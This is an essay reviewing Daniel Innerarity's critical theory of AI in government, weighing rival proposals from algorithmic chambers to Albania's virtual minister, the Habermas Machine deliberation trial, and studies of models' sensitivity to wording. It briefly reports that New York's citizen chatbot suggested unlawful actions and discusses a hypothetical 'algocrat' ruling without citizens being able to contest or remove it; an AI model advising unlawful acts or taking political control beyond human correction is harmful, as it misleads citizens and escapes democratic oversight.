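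The book brings together much of the earlier work. The headings of chapter 10 closely follow those of the December article, and chapter 12 covers algorithmic justice and deliberation. Chapter 14, whose title refers to epistemic reasons for democratic resistance, keeps the structure of the article in *AI & Society*. Innerarity therefore keeps both arguments, and he ends the last chapter before the conclusion with the more vulnerable one.

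The introduction adds a comparison of three responses to the handover. One is to stop. In 2023 scientists and technology entrepreneurs signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Innerarity opposes it at some length. He argues that a pause would favour companies that already have large models, push research into secrecy and delay benefits in medicine. He also finds the letter incoherent, since six months could hardly neutralize a threat to humanity. This last argument is too hasty, because a pause may be a reasonable first step even if it doesn't remove the threat. He also says the letter exaggerates what AI can do, a judgment from 2024 that depends heavily on the state of the technology at the time.

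Ethical codes are another response. Innerarity thinks they slow technology too little, whereas a pause would slow it too much. The codes have multiplied and grown more alike, and they can end up changing nothing about what companies already planned to do. His example is a search engine that is transparent and discriminates against nobody. It would comply with an ethical code, yet one private company would still control much of the public's access to information. The example is convincing, but it is slightly at odds with the UNESCO report, where he had listed company ethics committees among the institutions that could help make AI legitimate.

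Innerarity's own response is political critique in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists who looked for hidden relations of power in what people took for granted. He thinks a critic should ask what structures allow people to do the right thing or prevent them from doing it, and should insist that things could be otherwise. He wants an idea of control that avoids both surrender and the illusion of controlling everything.

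He illustrates this with the British Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. People eventually got cars under control through safer cars and better rules, rather than by keeping them at walking pace. The example is encouraging, but it depends on accidents that people could see and learn from, and the harm from a bad ranking in a welfare office may not be as visible.

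Urteaga (2026), in *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, praises the book for avoiding both pessimism and optimism, and remarks approvingly that it raises more questions than it gives categorical answers. This is also the book's main shortcoming for a reader who wants to know when a government has kept enough control.

### Common sense and a "democracy of recommendations"

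After the book came out, Innerarity repeated its argument in a conversation with a political scientist from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC). In UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he describes common sense as the ability to grasp a situation and fill in missing information. He says that machines lack it and that "everything has to be spelled out for them".

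Innerarity mentions a case in the Netherlands where, by his account, an algorithm mistook an error by migrants with poor Dutch for fraud, and the benefits system turned them down. He says a human would have understood immediately. Perhaps, but a clerk ordered to treat every error as fraud might also have turned them down, and Innerarity's own history of bureaucracy explains why. His firmer contrast is that people could at least ask a bureaucrat for his reasons, whereas nobody can say exactly why some automated systems reached a decision.

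Innerarity calls algorithmic governance "unstoppable" and wants conditions and limits for it. He is much more hostile to what he calls a democracy of recommendations, in which governments would infer what we "really" want from our digital footprints, as Amazon does. Urteaga quotes the book's explanation that this is tempting because recommendation systems suggest instead of imposing, and promise to satisfy our preferences instead of prescribing them. Innerarity replies in the interview that what people want depends on what they say they want, not on what others infer. This is a sound rule for politics, because a person can dispute an inference only if her own word counts for more. It is less certain as psychology, because people misreport what they want, although their behavior can also be a poor guide, as when someone watches videos until two in the morning.

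The interviewer asks whether deliberative democracy might be a necessary fiction. Innerarity agrees that it is a fiction and says it helps set a limit to merely adding up interests. He admits that he doesn't really know how to achieve it, even though he had made deliberation his answer to algorithmic unfairness.

He also worries about voters who judge governments only by results. Educated, democratic people have told him that the Chinese model is "not so bad after all". He thinks academics need to make a more appealing case for democratic procedures, but he doesn't think the job is theirs alone. If democracies can't deal with climate change and inequality, he says, they will become increasingly powerless against people willing to sacrifice everything else for results.

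## Rival views of AI in government and the evidence

Innerarity would let governments automate a great deal as long as citizens and their representatives choose the goals. Some people think he gives AI too small a role, given how badly parliaments work, while others think he underrates the harm AI already does. In *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?*, Nasi (2025) says AI could worsen the present crisis of democracy, relieve it, or overcome it by replacing representative government.

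### The case for more AI

Tudela Aranda, a lawyer for the regional parliament of Aragon, makes a strong case for relief in *Gobierno, Parlamento, Democracia e Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). His best example is the reports on cost and feasibility that a government sends to parliament with a bill. Governments and oppositions both treat these reports as a formality, and he suspects this is largely because the opposition has no practical way to check them.

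In the transport example, an opposition councillor could use AI to rerun the forecast behind plan A and check whether passengers would really save 6 minutes. Tudela Aranda would also attach a timetable of goals to important laws, so that parliament could later make ministers explain any they missed. He thinks parliaments badly need the help, because the executive's resources have grown much faster than theirs.

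He calls AI in politics a necessity because he expects somebody to use it whatever parliament does. If parliament doesn't test the government's promises, outside groups will, and they will present their verdicts as objective to citizens who already distrust politicians. He therefore thinks inaction is the greatest risk. He also thinks people may come to prefer results to democratic values, and points to El Salvador, where President Bukele is popular for his apparent success against crime despite violations of fundamental rights.

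Innerarity could accept nearly all of this, since Tudela Aranda wants software to check decisions rather than make them. The proposal is weakest on the balance of power between government and opposition. The government will have the same tools as the opposition, plus more data and staff, so AI could widen the gap it is supposed to close. Much of the promised benefit is still hypothetical, and Tudela Aranda took part of his list of benefits from ChatGPT. Nasi mentions that Estonia's parliament uses AI to transcribe its meetings and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses it to analyse documents, but he found no definitive data on whether AI significantly improves public services. New York's chatbot for citizens reportedly suggested unlawful actions.

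In *SmartDemocracy*, Aguilar Blanc (2025) designs a constitution with three chambers. All adult citizens belong to the first, which must approve every law. The second has 150 to 500 members, chosen by a weighted lottery from people with relevant expertise, a direct stake in the issue or experience of living in an affected community. The third is an AI system that simulates the effects of proposed laws and rates their risk.

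Aguilar Blanc says the AI chamber has no coercive power because it cannot veto anything, but its rating sets the majority that a law needs. A low-risk law needs a simple majority, a medium-risk law 55%, and a high-risk law 60% and at least 90 days of deliberation. A housing law supported by 57% of voters would therefore pass if the system rated it medium risk, but fail with the same votes if the system rated it high risk.

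Many constitutions also require larger majorities for some decisions, but they usually specify the subjects in advance. Here the software classifies each proposal, and one of its criteria for medium risk is a significant effect on how benefits and burdens are distributed. A law that moves money from rich to poor could therefore need a larger majority than a law that keeps the current distribution, which is a political choice in favour of people who are already well off. A simple fix would be to publish the rating without changing the required majority.

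Some of Aguilar Blanc's safeguards are better than anything Innerarity offers. A committee of 21 citizens, chosen by lot, reviews every opinion before publication. If it rejects fewer than 5% of them for two quarters in a row, outside auditors check whether its members have become too deferential. This could push the committee to reject sound opinions to avoid an audit, but Aguilar Blanc recognizes that people who can overrule a machine may stop doing so. He also requires citizens to approve each law directly, whereas Innerarity never specifies how explicitly they must authorize an automated procedure.

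### Harm without a takeover

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024) argues in *Por qué la IA debilita la democracia y qué hacer al respecto* that AI, as companies and governments now develop and use it, weakens both the principles of democracy (liberty, equality, fraternity, the rule of law and tolerance) and the knowledge that citizens need to practise it. Citizens need to be able to tell what is real and to trust one another, which becomes harder when software manipulates them or shows them only what they already believe.

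Coeckelbergh thinks AI is already doing damage, though he says AI taking political control may well remain science fiction. A Dutch court stopped a welfare surveillance system because it violated human rights, and critics accused Austria's employment service of using profiles that discriminated against some job seekers. He also cites an index by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that more than half of advanced democracies use AI surveillance.

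This seriously challenges Innerarity's 2023 conclusion that people exaggerate the fear of AI taking over democracy. He may be right about a takeover but too relaxed about what else could go wrong. Innerarity could reply that he discusses many of the same harms in his UNESCO report. He could add that Coeckelbergh is closer to him than the book's title suggests, since Coeckelbergh rejects both pessimism and the idea that technology develops beyond human control. They differ mainly in their remedies. Coeckelbergh wants to democratize the development of AI and renew civic education and culture, whereas Innerarity puts more weight on the design of institutions.

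The evidence for Coeckelbergh's examples is uneven. He uses Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook data for political campaigns, as a case of voter manipulation. But Nasi reports that political microtargeting persuades people less than many feared, and that there is no evidence that deepfakes have significantly increased the spread of disinformation. He also cites a study of more than three decades of online discussion, which found that toxic talk persisted as platforms and social norms changed. The welfare and surveillance cases are stronger because the harm doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded. Nasi concludes that AI is, on the whole, adding to the crisis of democracy, mostly because it increases inequalities of power and strengthens authoritarian governments.

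Acosta Yparraguirre shares Coeckelbergh's concern about knowledge and uses Innerarity's 2020 article to support it. In *La inteligencia artificial y el fin del Estado Constitucional y la Democracia*, he cites the article for the question of whether we want powerful digital machines to control our lives. He also quotes page 90, where Innerarity writes that automation will make us rethink categories such as "subject, action, responsibility, knowledge or work". So Innerarity saw automation as changing what it means to act and be responsible, as well as a problem for government.

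Acosta Yparraguirre doesn't criticize the article, but he approaches its question differently, worrying most about false information. He calls the principle of truth non-negotiable in a democracy, while Innerarity and Colomina had described democracy as a regime of opinion. The two views are compatible if citizens need true facts in order to disagree about what to do. His main safeguard for political and judicial decisions is less convincing. He wants a human official to supervise them and have the final say, but an official who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy that rule.

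### The benevolent algocrat

Neither side has yet considered a machine that governs well, which the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman described in a debate with Innerarity on 30 January 2024. According to CaixaForum Macaya's notes on the event, *¿La IA salvará la democracia o la destruirá?* (2024), he imagined an "algocrat" that had learned from all recorded human knowledge, made political decisions and consulted people when it determined this was necessary. It would not be democratic, but it might solve problems more efficiently.

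Lechterman then raised an objection to his own model. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. Citizens under an algocrat would be in the same position. Lechterman suggested that they could escape domination only if the algocrat's decisions were guaranteed to follow the collective interest. But that guarantee seems only to ensure that the master is kind. To end the domination, citizens would also need the power to contest the algocrat's decisions and remove it.

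This argument helps Innerarity more than his own claims about what machines can't do, because it applies however capable the algocrat is. He can also use it to reply to the bus passenger who would rather have 5 extra minutes a day than a share in authorship. If the algocrat later takes those minutes away, she won't be able to vote to get them back.

The scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a milder version of the proposal. According to Nasi, Sætra thinks AI could serve political goals better than the current representative system if people keep control mechanisms and decide society's direction and fundamental goals. Nasi contrasts Sætra's view with Innerarity's and argues that an AI takeover is impossible because no system could give a definitive answer to social problems. But parliaments can't give definitive answers either, and they still govern. Sætra's condition is also very close to Innerarity's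 position in the Siri column. Innerarity's best answer to Sætra is therefore his later view that goals and means influence each other, so people who hand over all the means lose part of their control over the goals.

### Can AI help form a common will?

In the same debate, Innerarity criticized the physicist César Hidalgo's proposal to give each citizen an avatar that would learn her opinions and negotiate with other people's avatars. He argued that knowing what everybody wants isn't enough to reach agreement, and pointed out that politicians often have to negotiate because experts who fully know one another's positions still can't agree.

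AI might still help with the negotiation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this in Britain with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Its procedure went as follows:

1. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse.
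3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select one.
4. The members criticized the selected statement, and the system revised it.

The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. In one, a participant in each group also wrote statements as a human mediator, and the others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. After deliberation, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenters' views while respecting the majority's position. They repeated the main results with a representative sample of the British public.

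The effects are modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the trial doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. The participants also weren't making a real decision, and people may endorse a statement about childcare more readily when it won't raise their taxes. But the system ran on a model from 2022, and today's models would probably write better statements.

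The trial challenges Innerarity's tendency to treat AI as something that records past preferences, because here it helped people form new ones. But it also supports him by providing some evidence that citizens revise their views when they encounter other people's reasons. He could welcome AI as a mediator and still object to letting it announce the result. Someone chose the voting rule in step 3, and a different rule could have selected a different statement. He could add that a democracy needs opposition as well as agreement, since the majority may be wrong.

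Taiwan's vTaiwan process used software called Pol.is to collect opinions from thousands of people, group them and find points of consensus, which helped the government write new rules for Uber. Aguilar Blanc cites a finding that 80% of the 26 issues vTaiwan handled between 2015 and 2018 led to decisive government action. That rate is impressive, but 26 issues is a small sample, and they may have been unusually well suited to the process. Nasi notes that such platforms remain rare and that mostly academics and practitioners know about them.

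### Would citizens accept automated rule?

Surveys suggest that quite a few Europeans like the idea of automated government. Nasi cites a 2019 survey by Spain's IE University in which almost a quarter of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 the university asked Europeans about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an algorithm. About half were in favour, and in Spain about two thirds were.

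Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and both partly measure what people think of politicians. Someone who wants fewer parliamentarians may endorse an algorithm in a survey without wanting to be governed by it. More specific questions find less support. Nasi reports research on the European Union which found that citizens would regard political decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate, while other studies found more acceptance when people and algorithms decided together. Germans were sceptical about AI in high-level politics but fairly willing to accept it for administrative tasks.

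Voters have been even less enthusiastic. Andrew Gray stood for the British parliament in Selby and Ainsty with a programme he had drawn up by using machine learning to find consensus among citizens' opinions. He promised to keep consulting them this way if elected, and won 99 votes, or 0.3%. The result is weak evidence about the method, since unknown independents usually lose badly, but it doesn't suggest much unmet demand either.

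In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister and said it would make public procurement free of corruption. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The following month, Rama announced plans for 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's deputies, to follow parliamentary sessions and brief them.

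The "minister" never held power as a human minister does, because a politician remained formally answerable for it. Innerarity should find that reassuring, but the title could still mislead people about whom to blame. Software might well stop an official from favouring his cousin when comparing bids, but it can't stop someone from writing the tender so that only the cousin's company qualifies. Whoever sets the criteria also decides how much a low price matters compared with quality or local jobs.

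Innerarity would say that popularity doesn't settle the matter, since people can want something that ends their self-government. But his own condition that the people must expressly authorize algorithmic governance makes this reply harder to defend. If 60% of Albanians voted for an algocrat, they would seem to have authorized it. He needs to add that the people must be able to withdraw the authorization and must keep enough human expertise in government to make withdrawal practical.

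### Do machines lack common sense?

Innerarity's claim that machines lack common sense is too strong for today's language models, which routinely act on vague instructions. A weaker, more defensible claim is that a model, unlike someone with common sense, may not recognize the same question in different words.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this on four models, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and asking each wording five times. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On one set of questions, answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small model, disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. The models tested were small or old, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

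A welfare office should check whether an AI system's decisions depend on phrasing, because claimants describe the same situation in different words. If they do, people who write badly or in a second language may lose money for no good reason. Innerarity's Dutch example, in which an algorithm apparently mistook migrants' errors for fraud, is a failure of roughly this kind. Human clerks are inconsistent too, so an office would have to test both to know which was worse.

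Models also fail at some tasks that people find easy, though these have little to do with politics. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compared people and models on tasks that require looking carefully at an image, such as counting faces or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, or 10.6%.

These exams can't measure political judgment in Innerarity's sense, because every question has a correct answer. An exam could test whether a model identifies full buses as dangerous in an epidemic, and a correct answer would weaken one of his examples of what machines miss. But no answer key could specify how much a minute saved in the poorest district should count.

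In the 2024 debate, Lechterman told Innerarity that researchers were making progress on models that include emotions and come closer to the human brain. According to CaixaForum Macaya, Innerarity replied that his position could change if they succeeded. He conceded more than he needed to, because even if a model understood the passengers perfectly, the city would still have to decide whose time mattered most, and the passengers would still have a claim to take part in that decision.
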